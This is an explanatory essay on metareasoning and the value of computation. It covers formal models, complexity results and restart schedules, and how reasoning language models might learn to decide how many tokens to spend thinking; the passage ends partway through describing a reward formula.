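# When simple rules for budgeting computation stop being enough: the training conditions that call for explicit reasoning about the value of computation

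## What it means to budget computation

Metareasoning is the process of deciding which computations to carry out, and when to stop and act. A chess program does this when it selects lines of play to examine and then settles on a move. A doctor does it when deciding whether to think further about a case or start treatment. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, describes it as solving the problem of how to solve a problem. Real systems need metareasoning because each computation uses money or electricity, or delays the answer. With unlimited time and hardware, a system could compute everything relevant before acting.

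Choosing computations well can replace a great deal of raw computing. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) describes the match in which IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5. Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions per second, while Kasparov evaluated about three and played at almost the same level. He probably made up part of the difference by judging each position better, but he made up much of it by knowing which positions were worth evaluating.

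### The metalevel decision problem

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, gave the problem a precise form, which they call the metalevel decision problem. The "object-level" decision is which option to take in the world, and the "metalevel" decision is what to compute before taking it. The system faces several options of uncertain worth, along with a stock of computations that would each return some evidence about them. The state *s* is the list of results so far. In every state the system either runs one more computation, at cost *c*, or stops. On stopping it takes the option that looks best, and its expected payoff is

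U(s) = maxᵢ μᵢ(s),

where μᵢ(s) is the expected worth of option *i* given the results in *s*. A policy for this problem assigns "stop" or a particular computation to each state. Its score is the expected worth of the option it ends up taking, minus *c* times the expected number of computations.

Suppose a system must choose between option A, which is worth 0.5 for certain, and option B, which is equally likely to be worth 0.2 or 0.9. B's expected value is 0.55, so a system that stops at once takes B. If the system could first run one computation that reveals B's true value, it would take B when B is worth 0.9 and A when B is worth 0.2. Its expected value would then be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70, a gain of 0.15. If the resources the computation uses are worth 0.10, the system comes out 0.05 ahead by running it, but if they are worth 0.20, it should take B without running the computation.

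The whole gain comes from cases where the result changes the choice. If A were worth only 0.1, B would be the better choice whatever the computation revealed, so running it would have no value, even though it would be just as informative. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2027) builds a general account of search on the principle that a computation has value only through its effect on the final decision. The account leaves out cases where an internal step itself alters the world, such as deliberation that continues while the system acts.

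Hay and colleagues distinguish metareasoning from the better-known bandit problem, in which a gambler pulls levers with unknown payouts and every pull is a real bet. In metareasoning the pulls are simulated, and a simulated pull usually takes the same amount of computation whether the lever is good or bad, so there is less reason to avoid levers that look poor. Bandit methods also have no rule for when to stop, because their designers had endless sequences of pulls in mind.

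Hay and colleagues proved that the average number of computations under the best policy is no more than the gain from perfect information divided by *c*. In the example with cost 0.20, that bound is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75, less than one computation, which confirms that the system should not start. The bound limits only the average, and a single run can go on much longer. In another of their examples, one option succeeds half the time and the other succeeds with probability either 1/3 or 2/3, each equally likely. Each computation simulates one trial of the uncertain option, and all that matters is the number of successes minus the number of failures. At a suitably low cost, the best policy is to keep sampling while that difference is −1, 0 or 1 and stop when it reaches two in either direction. Most runs end quickly, but successes and failures can keep alternating, so no fixed number of samples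 is enough for every run. The right amount of computation therefore depends on the results of earlier computations, but a system could follow this policy just by keeping a tally and checking it against a threshold.

### One-step and full value

The value of computation is how much a computation is expected to improve the final decision, minus the value of the resources it uses. Calculating it requires an assumption about what happens after the computation. Here *e* stands for a computation, s′ for the state after its result comes in, and E for an average over possible results.

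The one-step value assumes that the system must stop and decide right after *e*:

one-step value of e = E[U(s′)] − U(s) − c.

The full value assumes that the system chooses all later computations as well as possible. That takes a second quantity, V(s), the best score the system can expect from state *s* onwards:

V(s) = max { U(s), maxₑ ( E[V(s′)] − c ) }

full value of e = E[V(s′)] − U(s) − c.

The literature calls the one-step value "myopic" and the full value "dynamic". They are equal in the example with A and B because nothing remains to compute after one computation. In general, V(s′) is at least as large as U(s′) because the system can always stop, so the dynamic value is never below the myopic value. The difference is the value of the further computations that *e* leads to. Callaway and colleagues describe an official deciding whether to evacuate a city before a tornado. One simulation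 may be too noisy to rule out evacuation, while two or more together could, so a system that looks only one step ahead can stop too early.

A system is optimal if it always runs the computation with the highest full value and stops when none is positive. But V is defined recursively, so calculating it means working through every sequence of results that might follow. Tuisov observes that this is generally as hard as the original search problem. Calculating the one-step value requires considering only the next result, which is the main reason it is popular.

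### A price or a hard budget

So far, each unit of computing has reduced the reward by some amount. With this kind of penalty, a system can consider each problem separately and keep computing as long as the expected gain exceeds the penalty. A hard budget instead sets a total amount of computing that the system cannot exceed, with no penalty for computing below that total.

Under a budget, the state has to include the amount left, *b*, because the best action may depend on whether fifty computations remain or one, even when the results so far are the same. If *e* uses τ of the budget, its full value becomes E[V(s′, b − τ)] − U(s), with no cost term. Suppose the system choosing between A and B has a budget of one computation and no other use for it. It should then always learn B's value, since leftover computation would be useless. As Tuisov shows, the gain from a computation before costs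 is never negative, because the system can always ignore the result and take the option it would have taken anyway.

If the budget has another use, spending the single computation on B means giving up what it would have gained elsewhere, and the system should leave B alone if that forgone gain is more than 0.15. A hard budget thus creates a minimum gain that a computation must offer to be worth running, which the system has to work out from the alternatives. A common shortcut is to divide each computation's gain by the amount of the resource it uses and pick the highest ratio. Tuisov warns that this is a heuristic and that justifying it takes further assumptions, for instance that the resource is divisible.

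### Early history

The idea has two independent origins in 1968. One is a paper by the engineer James Matheson on the economic value of analysis, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). Two years before Matheson's paper, Ronald Howard had set out information value theory, which puts a money value on learning an uncertain fact. Matheson applied this theory to calculations.

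Matheson's example is a company bidding for a contract. It knows only that its costs will be between zero and $1 million and that the lowest rival bid will be between zero and $2 million. Its best bid is therefore $1.25 million, with an expected profit of $281,250. A prototype would reveal the company's costs exactly and raise the expected profit to $291,667, but that gain is less than the $20,000 the prototype costs to build. Simulations are cheaper, at $400 to set up and $350 each. The third simulation adds $440 of expected profit and the fourth only $310, so the company should run three. After paying for them, it expects a profit of $282,070, which is $820 more than it would expect without any analysis.

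The other origin is the work of the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed controlling chess search in the same way. Good also coined the term "Type II rationality" to distinguish behaviour that takes into account the resources that reasoning uses. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) dates that distinction to 1952, though Hay and colleagues place it after the chess proposal.

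Horvitz and colleagues applied the idea to medicine, calling it the "expected value of computation". In their example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly shows signs of breathing difficulty, and a computer assistant must recommend for or against a mechanical ventilator. Delay could cause cardiac arrest if she is in respiratory failure, but an unneeded ventilator would expose her to a long hospital stay and the risk of pneumonia. The assistant can take more time to refine its estimate of the probability of respiratory failure, and that delay does harm only if she is in failure. The expected harm from another second of computing therefore depends on the probability that the assistant is trying to estimate.

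Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied these ideas to game playing in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989). Their algorithm valued each search step as if it were the last, then took the step with the highest estimate. They showed that this assumption does not hold in general, but their Othello program still soundly beat alpha-beta, a standard search method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same evaluation function. By 1991 Russell and Wefald had formulated metareasoning as a sequential decision problem with an explicit model of what computations return, and Hay and colleagues later built on that formulation.

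### Tokens and reasoning models

Budgeting computation was a specialist subject for a long time. It became a practical question for language model developers once their models began to work through problems at length before answering.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. It writes one token at a time, and each token takes another pass through the network, so the number of tokens is a convenient measure of computation. Reasoning models are language models that developers train, largely by rewarding correct results, to write out intermediate working before a final answer. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1, in September 2024. The working can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and longer working often produces a better answer on hard problems in mathematics or programming.

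A language model might use a hundred tokens or fifty thousand on the same problem, and each token takes up hardware and keeps the user waiting. Someone therefore has to decide how long the model thinks. A developer can cap the length of its reasoning, let users choose an effort level, or subtract a small penalty per token from the reward during training. Doing none of these is also a decision, because a reward for correct answers alone does not penalize longer thinking.

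The metalevel decision problem maps fairly directly onto a language model's working. A stretch of working is a computation, ending the working and answering is stopping, a per-token penalty is the penalty for computing, and a cap on tokens is a hard budget. The fit is loose in one respect, because Hay and colleagues assume that the system knows the probability of each result a computation might return. A language model starts without these probabilities, and any sense it has of whether another thousand tokens would help must come from training.

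### Rules of thumb and run-time estimates

Training could produce that sense in different forms. One is a budgeting rule, a fixed or learned mapping from easily computed cues to an amount of computation, such as two hundred tokens for a sum and eight thousand for a proof. Unlike such a rule, explicit value-of-computation reasoning estimates the gain from computation at run time and compares it with the current penalty for using computation or with other uses of the budget.

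Explicit reasoning can be partly learned. Callaway and colleagues' method scores each computation by a weighted sum of the one-step gain, the gain from perfect information and the cost. It learns the weights from practice but calculates the gains anew in each state. On a yes-or-no prediction task that allowed up to 29 computations, it came within 5.2 per cent of the best possible policy at every computation cost tested.

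Making such estimates also takes computation. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) propose judging the whole program by how well it does on the machine it has to run on. Time spent deciding what to compute then counts against the program like any other time, so a crude rule that takes almost no computation may do better than a careful estimate.

In the choice between A and B, a simple rule can do as well as explicit reasoning about the value of computation. Suppose a system meets this choice many times, and computing deducts 0.10 from its score on half the occasions and 0.20 on the rest. Always computing and never computing both average 0.55. Computing only when the gain of 0.15 exceeds the current deduction averages 0.575. A rule that computes whenever the deduction is below 0.15 achieves the same average without estimating anything, because the gain is the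 same every time and training can build it into the threshold. A system that compares gain with deduction and one that follows this rule would behave identically until they met a problem with a different gain.

A penalty for computation, even one that changes, is therefore not enough to require explicit reasoning about the value of computation. The remaining question is which features of a training distribution, meaning the range of problems, penalties and limits that a system meets in training, would make every simple rule inadequate. The main candidates are penalties that vary widely from problem to problem, budgets shared by several problems, subtasks whose results affect one another, and long tasks in which the benefits of computation come late.

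## When a simple budgeting rule counts as insufficient

Strictly speaking, no system ever has to reason explicitly about the value of computation. In the metalevel decision problem of Hay and colleagues, the best policy assigns one choice to each state, either "stop" or a particular computation. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) similarly proves that, for a broad class of systems that alternate between planning and acting, some best policy always depends only on the current states of the world and the planning program. If training covers finitely many problems, and each allows finitely many computations, there are finitely many states, so someone with unlimited storage could work out the best choice for each one in advance and put it in a table. The system would then look up its state and follow the entry, without estimating the gain from any computation.

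This argument still holds when prices change. The current price per unit of computing becomes part of the state, as the remaining budget does, and the table gets longer. Filling in each entry still requires reasoning about the value of computation, but that reasoning happens during training instead of at run time.

However, the table soon becomes impractically large. In the yes-or-no prediction task of Callaway and colleagues, the state is a count of the results for and against, so 29 computations give only 465 states. Another of their tasks, a choice among up to five options with at most 24 computations, has about 131 million. In a third, the system plans a path through a tree and can use a computation to reveal whether the reward at a location is +1 or −1. Each location is either unseen, +1 or −1, so the largest tree, with 127 locations, has 3¹²⁷ states, or about 4 × 10⁶⁰. Callaway and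 colleagues calculated the best policy for trees of 7 and 15 locations but not for larger ones, which would have taken much longer than six hours.

Explicit reasoning can therefore be "necessary" only relative to some limit on storage, running time or training data, because without one the table always suffices.

### Three kinds of insufficiency

A budgeting rule can be insufficient in reward, in size or under change.

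Insufficiency in reward means that the best available rule loses more than a set amount. Take a class of rules, such as everything a network of a certain size can compute from certain cues. Write J(r) for the average score of rule r after paying for computation, and J* for the best average score that any system could get on the same hardware. The class is insufficient if

J* − maxᵣ J(r) > ε,

where ε is the largest loss that the designer will accept. In the earlier choice between A and B, always computing averaged 0.55 and computing only at the low price averaged 0.575. Always computing is therefore insufficient if ε is 0.01 and sufficient if ε is 0.05.

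To show that a rule is insufficient in this sense, an experimenter would train the best rule possible and compare it with an explicit reasoner on fresh problems from the same distribution, counting the computation the reasoner uses for its own estimates. A low score for the rule does not prove this by itself, because the training may have been poor. Callaway and colleagues trained a standard deep reinforcement learning network on the choice among options. It averaged 0.58, while the best policy, which they calculated in advance state by state, averaged 0.66. A table of that policy's choices would have closed the gap without estimating anything at run time, so the network fell short because it had not learned the right choices.

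A simple rule is insufficient in size when a good enough version exists but is too large to store or takes too much data to learn. To test for this, an experimenter would make the problems steadily larger, find the smallest rule or the shortest training that still reaches a target score, and check whether that requirement grows much faster than it does for an explicit reasoner. In the tree task, the table grows from about 2,000 entries to 4 × 10⁶⁰, while Callaway and colleagues' method has four weights at every tree size. In the task of choosing among options, their method averaged 0.65 after fewer than a fifth of the network's training episodes. But the comparison favours their method, because they gave it an exact model of what each computation might return. The method also needs more running time in exchange for using less storage, because one of its terms is the gain from perfect information,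 and the time needed to calculate that term exactly grows exponentially with the number of unknowns.

A short program might reproduce a policy that would otherwise need a very long table, but complexity theorists have shown that this is not always possible. Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, constructed decision problems in which a small, shallow circuit can represent the effects and reward of every action, while representing the best policy is NP-complete. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Allender, Arora and colleagues (2002), in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, found problems with short descriptions for which no reasonably small circuit gives even a roughly good policy,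 provided that a widely believed conjecture about complexity holds. Liberatore, in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, reached a similar conclusion about storing policies exactly.

These results give explicit reasoning only limited support. A small circuit can imitate any program that runs quickly, so Allender and colleagues' result rules out fast explicit reasoners as well as compact rules. Explicit reasoning has an advantage only when it has more time to run. In Feng and Zhong's problems, a system could store the small description and search for the best action when it needs one, though the search might take exponential time. The proofs all concern decision problems in general, and none of these papers shows that decisions about computing have the same property.

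A rule is insufficient under change if it works in training but fails, without retraining, when prices, the value of a good answer or the budget change. The earlier rule, which computes whenever the price is below 0.15, works at any price. But if option A's worth falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the computation becomes useless, and the rule still spends 0.10 on it whenever the price is low. An experimenter can detect this kind of failure by freezing the system, changing one quantity, and comparing the system with a copy retrained under the new conditions.

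Training cannot select against a failure that never occurs during training. If a simple budgeting rule fails only when conditions change in ways absent from training, the designer has a reason to want explicit reasoning about the value of computation, but training has no pressure to produce it. If the designer adds those changes to the training distribution, a rule must handle them to avoid losing reward, and it may have to be much larger to do so.

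### From a fixed cutoff to a run-time estimate

Several designs fall between a plain rule and full explicit reasoning. The simplest is a fixed cutoff, such as a language model that always stops thinking after 4,000 tokens. A more flexible system chooses the cutoff from cues such as the type of problem, the current price or a tally of results so far. A more advanced system might use a trained predictor to estimate, from the working so far, that another thousand tokens would raise the chance of a correct answer by three percentage points. The system would continue if that increase, multiplied by the reward for a correct answer, exceeded the price of those tokens.

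In the most explicit case, the system calculates at run time how much more computation would help, using a model of its own progress. Lin's planner keeps an upper and a lower bound on the cost of reaching its goal and uses them, without any training data, to predict the gain from one more round of planning.

A trained predictor is hard to classify because it stores what it learned, as a cue-based rule does, but outputs an estimated gain that the system can compare with a penalty for computation. It is best to count it as explicit reasoning when the gain and the penalty enter the decision separately, so that the system can use the same estimate when the penalty changes. By this definition, a network that outputs only "continue" or "stop" is a budgeting rule, however sophisticated. So is a network that outputs a single score from which training has already subtracted the penalty, because it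 cannot adjust to a new one.

Even a separate estimate of the gain can become outdated when the penalty per computation changes. The penalty doesn't affect the one-step gain, but it does affect the full value, because it determines how many later computations will be worth doing. Callaway and colleagues calculated the exact full value in the yes-or-no task and fitted a formula to it. At a penalty of 0.001 per computation, the best fit was 0.76 times the gain from perfect information, plus 0.46 times the one-step gain, minus 4.5 times the penalty. At a penalty of 0.1, it was the one-step gain minus the penalty.

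Suppose a system learned the second formula and the penalty per computation then fell to 0.001. After one result in favour of "yes", one more result could at worst produce a tie, so the one-step gain would be zero and the system would stop, however small the penalty. The loss can be considerable. Wherever the best policy made more than one observation, Callaway and colleagues' learned policy scored between 7 and 36 per cent higher than the one-step policy. A system that reasons explicitly about the value of computation can therefore still be insufficient under change.

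### Judging the whole program

Neither end of this range is better in itself. The way to compare them is Russell and Subramanian's standard of judging the whole program, which they call bounded optimality. For a machine M and a set of environments **E**, the bounded-optimal program is

l* = argmaxₗ V(l, M, **E**),

where l ranges over all the programs that M can run and V is the average score that the program achieves on that machine. A machine with finite memory can run only finitely many programs, so a best one always exists. This differs from Good's Type II rationality, which Russell and Subramanian interpret as seeking the best sequence of computations for each decision while leaving out the time needed to find that sequence. Under bounded optimality, metareasoning is one component that a program might contain, and it belongs there only if it raises the total score.

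In the simplest cases, a system does not need to reason explicitly about the value of computation. Russell and Subramanian considered a system with several decision procedures, each with a fixed running time *t* and an average quality *q*. They proved that with a known deadline, the best program runs only the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. They also proved that if each unit of time lowers the value of the result by a constant *c*, the best program runs only the procedure with the highest value of *q* − *ct*. Suppose three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is six seconds, the best program runs only the five-second procedure. The designer makes this comparison once, so the program contains no metareasoning.

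An uncertain deadline makes the best program longer but adds no estimates to it. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter that must read each handwritten address before the next letter arrives, at an unpredictable moment. Their best program runs a series of neural networks, from quick, inaccurate ones to slower, better ones. With letters arriving every ten seconds on average, it did about 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware. The designer again works out the order beforehand, and the sorter runs the networks in that order until the next letter arrives.

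Russell and Subramanian also constructed a program that copes with changes in time pressure. It runs the best procedure for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, four seconds, eight seconds and so on. In their simple setting, this program on a machine four times as fast does at least as well as one tailored to any particular pattern of deadlines. Faster hardware can therefore make up for some of the insufficiency that changing time pressure causes. If there is no deadline but delay steadily reduces the value of the result, the program also needs a target quality at which to stop, which the designer has to set for each rate of loss.

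In the environments these proofs use, estimating the value of computation at run time would help little. Each procedure's expected quality is the same for every letter, and no intermediate result reveals that one address is harder to read than another. When problems differ in ways that appear only during the work, a good program has to respond to those differences. It could check whether a tally has reached a threshold, or it could calculate the expected gain from more computation. Bounded optimality does not determine which it should do, and the answer can depend on the machine.

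### Why exact answers are out of reach

Explicit reasoning also has limits, because choosing computations perfectly is often intractable. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) proves this for three problems, each with a hard budget of N units of effort.

One problem is to decide whether N steps of computing time can be divided among separate tasks so that the total quality of their answers reaches a target. Each task has an exactly known performance profile, a curve giving the quality of its answer after each amount of computing time. In Conitzer and Sandholm's example, a newspaper company has to plan delivery routes in three cities before the trucks leave. With five hours of computing, the best division gives three to the first city and two to the second, for savings of 2.5. With one more hour, the best division gives all six to the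 third city instead, for savings of 4.

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this problem is NP-complete, even when the curves consist of straight segments without jumps. They proved only weak NP-completeness, so methods that are fast when the numbers are small may still exist. If every curve has diminishing returns throughout, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Conitzer and Sandholm doubt that real curves usually have this shape, since many algorithms go through a setup phase before they improve anything.

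Another problem is deciding which option to evaluate next when the system will eventually choose only one. For example, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper, each at a different site, and has time to test for silver and then for one of the other two. It should test for silver first. If it finds silver, only the gold test could still change its choice, so it tests for gold. Otherwise, it tests for copper. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether some optimal policy starts by evaluating a given option, even when each option allows at most one test, each test has two outcomes, and every final value is −1, 0 or 1.

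The remaining problem is choosing questions to identify the state of the world when the system gets a payoff only if it identifies the state with certainty. For example, a robot at the edge of a gap must determine whether it faces a staircase, a hole or a canyon. With time for one test, it should check whether it is indoors, because only that test can identify the gap by itself. With time for two, it should start by dropping an object and listening for it to land. That test has a one-step value of zero, but starting with it gives an expected payoff of 5/12, compared with 1/3 for any other first test. Deciding whether some policy with at most N questions reaches a target payoff is NP-hard even when each state allows only one answer to each question. In general it is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that researchers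 believe is much larger than NP.

Conitzer and Sandholm state that they do not intend these results as an argument against metareasoning. Their proofs concern exact answers in the worst case, and they leave to later research systems that are penalized for computation instead of working within a limit. The same difficulty applies to budgeting rules, since a compact, fast rule that always chose correctly would itself be a fast algorithm for these problems, so the realistic comparison is between imperfect rules and imperfect estimates.

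### The regress of reasoning about reasoning

A more philosophical objection is that explicit reasoning leads to an infinite regress. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) begin with a system that wants the policy π with the highest utility U(π). Finding it takes too much computation, so the system subtracts a penalty C(π) for the computation used to evaluate each policy and maximizes U(π) − C(π) instead. But that difference is a new function, U′(π), and maximizing it also takes computation, with its own penalty C′(π). Subtracting that penalty creates a third problem, and so on. Ortega and colleagues add that each problem is typically harder than the one before.

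Lin proved that planning the best mixture of thinking and acting is at most polynomially harder than solving the original planning problem. But the proof works by running the planner to completion and recording every state it passes through, so a system that followed this procedure would solve the whole problem before deciding whether to work on it.

Ortega and colleagues conclude that metareasoning cannot serve as the formal definition of rationality under limited resources, though they accept that systems may still use it. The regress of reasoning about reasoning is a problem for a working system only if every level has to be optimal, which bounded optimality does not require. A designer or a training process selects the whole program, and the program's topmost rule can be a simple one that the system never evaluates at run time.

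Methods often estimate the value of only one more step of computation. Hay and colleagues proved that a policy based on these one-step estimates never continues computing when the best policy would stop. It can still stop too early or choose the wrong computation. Lin's planner recalculates its one-step estimate at every step, so it can resume computing later if it stops.

A system can also reason about whether to calculate the value of a computation, without reasoning about that decision in turn. Tolpin and Shimony (2010), in *Rational Value of Information Estimation for Measurement Selection*, studied a program that chooses which measurement to make next. The usual method recalculates the value of every possible measurement after each result. Their version keeps the old values, treats them as gradually less certain, and uses a quick formula to judge whether recalculating one of them is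 likely enough to change the next choice. On two test problems, this greatly reduced computing time and only slightly reduced the reward. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues more generally that some metareasoning can do better than both no metareasoning and optimal metareasoning.

Callaway and colleagues tested whether estimating the value of computation still improves decisions when the time spent on the estimates is counted. In their tornado scenario, an official has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate, and each weather simulation takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Choosing the next simulation took one to three milliseconds. Even when they counted each choice as 3.6 seconds, the metareasoning took no more time in total than one simulation, and it led to better decisions at every simulation length they tried. The benefit was larger with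 30 cities than with 10.

The results do not include the time spent training the method beforehand, which is reasonable only if the official faces many such decisions. The method was also compared with an even division of simulations among the cities, which is a weak baseline. The experiment does not measure how much of the benefit a learned rule would have provided, such as one that sends more simulations to cities with mixed results so far. The low overhead also depends on an estimate taking far less compute than the computation it controls. When a language model writes out its reasoning about whether to continue, each of those tokens takes as much compute as a token of the working itself.

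## Problems whose computing costs vary widely

If one problem takes a hundred tokens to solve and the next takes ten thousand, it is natural to think that a system must weigh the value of computation case by case, since no single allowance seems to suit both. But a wide spread does not have this effect by itself. When the problems are separate and the price per token is constant, the total score over many problems is

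Σᵢ (Rᵢ − λTᵢ),

where Rᵢ is the reward from problem *i*, Tᵢ is the number of tokens spent on it and λ is the price of a token. Each term involves only one problem. Spending more on one problem doesn't change the price of tokens for the next, so the system gets the highest total by doing as well as it can on each problem alone. A fixed total that all the problems draw on would break this separation.

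Each problem then only requires a decision about when to give up. Suppose that the system recognizes a correct solution when it finds one but learns nothing else along the way. Let T be the number of tokens a problem would take, counted as infinite if the problem is unsolvable. If a solution is worth 1, a system that gives up after *t* tokens can expect

P(T ≤ t) − λ E[min(T, t)].

For a given penalty on computation and distribution of T, some value of *t* maximizes this. A designer or a training process can find that value once and store it, whether T ranges from 100 to 200 or from 100 to a million.

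### Easy, hard and unsolvable problems

Suppose that easy problems take 100 tokens, hard ones take 10,000 and some problems are unsolvable. A solution earns a reward of 1, and each token used subtracts 0.00005. If 100 tokens have not produced a solution, the problem is either hard or unsolvable. Continuing to 10,000 tokens would subtract another 9,900 × 0.00005 = 0.495, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that the problem is solvable now exceeds 0.495. Continuing but stopping before 10,000 would waste the extra tokens, because no problem is solved in that range.

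If half the problems are easy, 30 per cent are hard and 20 per cent are unsolvable, then 60 per cent of those left after 100 tokens are solvable, so the system should continue. A cutoff of 10,000 tokens averages 0.5475 per problem, compared with 0.495 for a cutoff of 100. If instead 20 per cent are hard and 30 per cent are unsolvable, only 40 per cent of the remaining problems are solvable and the best cutoff is 100. In both cases the best policy is a single stored cutoff, even though hard problems take a hundred times as many tokens as easy ones.

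A stored threshold also suffices if only the token price or only the mixture of problems changes. If a remaining problem has a 60 per cent chance of being solvable, the system should continue whenever a token costs less than about 0.00006. If the price is fixed at 0.00005, the system should continue whenever the chance is above 0.495. But if the chance and the price both change from case to case, a threshold on just one of them leads to some wrong decisions. The table shows the expected gain from continuing after 100 tokens, minus the cost.

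| Chance that the problem is solvable | Price 0.00002 | Price 0.00005 | Price 0.00008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.098 | −0.395 | −0.692 |
| 0.4 | 0.202 | −0.095 | −0.392 |
| 0.9 | 0.702 | 0.405 | 0.108 |

If all nine cases are equally common, the best fixed policy is never to continue, which gains nothing. The average gain is 0.090 for the best rule based only on the computing cost, 0.135 for the best rule based only on the chance, and 0.157 for comparing the two.

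A table of nine entries would work just as well, but it grows quickly when other quantities vary too. In general, a system should continue if *qv* > λL, where *q* is the chance of success, *v* is the value of a solution and L is the number of tokens still needed. If each of these four quantities had ten levels, a table would need 10,000 entries to replace the inequality.

Even with this much variation, a system does not strictly need to compare the two sides explicitly. The boundary between continuing and stopping is smooth and simple, so a small network could learn to output "continue" or "stop" directly from the same four quantities. Its decisions could match those of the explicit comparison almost exactly, though like other budgeting rules it might fail at prices outside the range it was trained on.

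### Heavy tails and restarts

Running times can vary much more than in this example. Some search programs make random choices, and an unlucky early choice can keep them running for a very long time. Their running times often have a "heavy tail", meaning the chance of a run lasting more than *t* steps falls so slowly as *t* grows that rare, very long runs account for most of the average.

Suppose a run has an even chance of finishing in 100 steps and otherwise takes a million. A system that lets every run finish needs 500,050 steps on average, while one that abandons any run unfinished after 100 steps and starts again with new random choices needs only 200. The best cutoff is again a single number, but finding it requires knowing the distribution of run lengths.

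Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman (1993) found a schedule for systems that know nothing about the distribution. The successive runs have lengths

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

so that every second run of a given length is followed by one twice as long. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025), which applies restarts to programs that plan a robot's movements, restates their main result. If the best strategy for someone who knows the distribution takes an expected time ℓ, the schedule takes at most a constant times ℓ log ℓ. Luby and colleagues also proved that this bound is tight in the worst case.

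In the example, the schedule takes about 1,800 steps on average, which is nine times as many as with the best cutoff but less than a two-hundredth of the number needed without restarts. The schedule makes no estimates and only checks whether a run has finished. A very simple rule can therefore handle extreme variation in computing time, provided that the designer can accept a slowdown that grows with the logarithm of the running time.

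The result only covers programs that are certain to succeed eventually, so the schedule has no point at which to give up on an unsolvable problem. Restarting helps only when long runs come from bad luck. Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so a new attempt can avoid an early mistake made in the previous one. But if a problem takes 10,000 tokens on every attempt, restarting partway through wastes the tokens already generated.

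### How many amounts of thinking are worth having

A system could keep a few standard amounts of computation and choose among them, instead of using one fixed cutoff or calculating a new amount for every problem. In *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?*, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2017) asked how many such amounts a system should have. They modelled an agent with a finite set of decision systems, each doing a different amount of computation, and studied it both in a single choice between two alternatives and in planning a series of actions with uncertain results.

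The best number of systems depended on how variable the environment was and how much time and effort it took to choose among them. When two was the best number, one system was fast but prone to error and the other was slow but accurate. This matches "dual-process" theories in psychology, which divide thought into quick intuition and slow deliberation. *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories* (Milli, Lieder and Griffiths, 2021) presents this division as a compromise between flexibility and the time and effort of choosing. It reports a plausible range of conditions in which the best pair includes a fast system that does not deliberate at all.

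Suppose a second system would add 0.05 to an agent's average score and a third would add another 0.01, before subtracting 0.02 per added system for the effort of choosing between them. The agent should then have two systems, even if every problem would ideally get a slightly different amount of thought.

When problems vary, it can therefore be worth having several amounts of thinking to choose from, even if it isn't worth estimating what each would gain. Milli and colleagues point out that the choice among systems can rest on learned associations between situations and systems, without any reasoning. A choice made this way would follow a budgeting rule. Their analysis still applies in that case, because a learner with more options takes longer to find out which is best and makes mistakes in the meantime.

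### Training a model to fit its thinking to the question

In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a small reasoning model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to begin each response with a word that selects one of three modes. "NoThink" is for answering as quickly as possible, "Short" for brief reasoning and "Long" for extended reasoning. During training, an answer counted as wrong if it came after more than 1,024 tokens in NoThink or 3,000 in Short. Long had no such limit. A correct answer received a reward of up to 1.3 in NoThink and up to 1.2 in Short, shrinking as the response grew, and a flat 1.0 in Long. NoThink therefore gave the highest reward for correct answers of up to about 800 tokens, Short for those between about 800 and 3,000, and Long for anything longer.

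On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the trained model averaged 2,811 tokens per response, 41 per cent fewer than the 4,796 it used before training. Accuracy fell from 79.6 to 78.2 per cent. The model mostly chose NoThink for the easiest problems and Long for the hardest, although its training included no difficulty labels. Kassenaar and colleagues also trained versions that always used the same mode. Matching the accuracy of the model that chose its own mode would have taken 27 per cent more tokens with a fixed amount of thinking. The savings were larger on easy school problems (76 per cent) and smaller on the AIME, a difficult American competition (12 per cent).

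An earlier attempt with two modes failed on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Within 30 to 50 training steps, the model was choosing the same mode every time. Kassenaar and colleagues attribute the failure to the task. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both levels of difficulty, and more tokens did not help the model solve the problems it failed. Because the benefit of extra thinking hardly varied with difficulty, there was no advantage in using different modes for different problems.

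In this design, the model chooses a mode from the question alone, before doing any work. This choice follows a learned rule based on cues, close to the fixed-cutoff end of the range. Two related methods instead let the length of the working vary freely and use the reward to shape it.

De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, based the reward directly on the value of computation. For a question *x*, a correct answer *y* and a piece of working *z*, the reward is

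log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ log l(z),

where π is the probability that the model gives to the answer, l(z) is the number of tokens in the working and γ is 0.1. The first two terms measure how much the working raises the probability of the correct answer. Because the cost is logarithmic, each doubling of the length costs the same amount, so the hundredth token costs about a tenth as much as the tenth.

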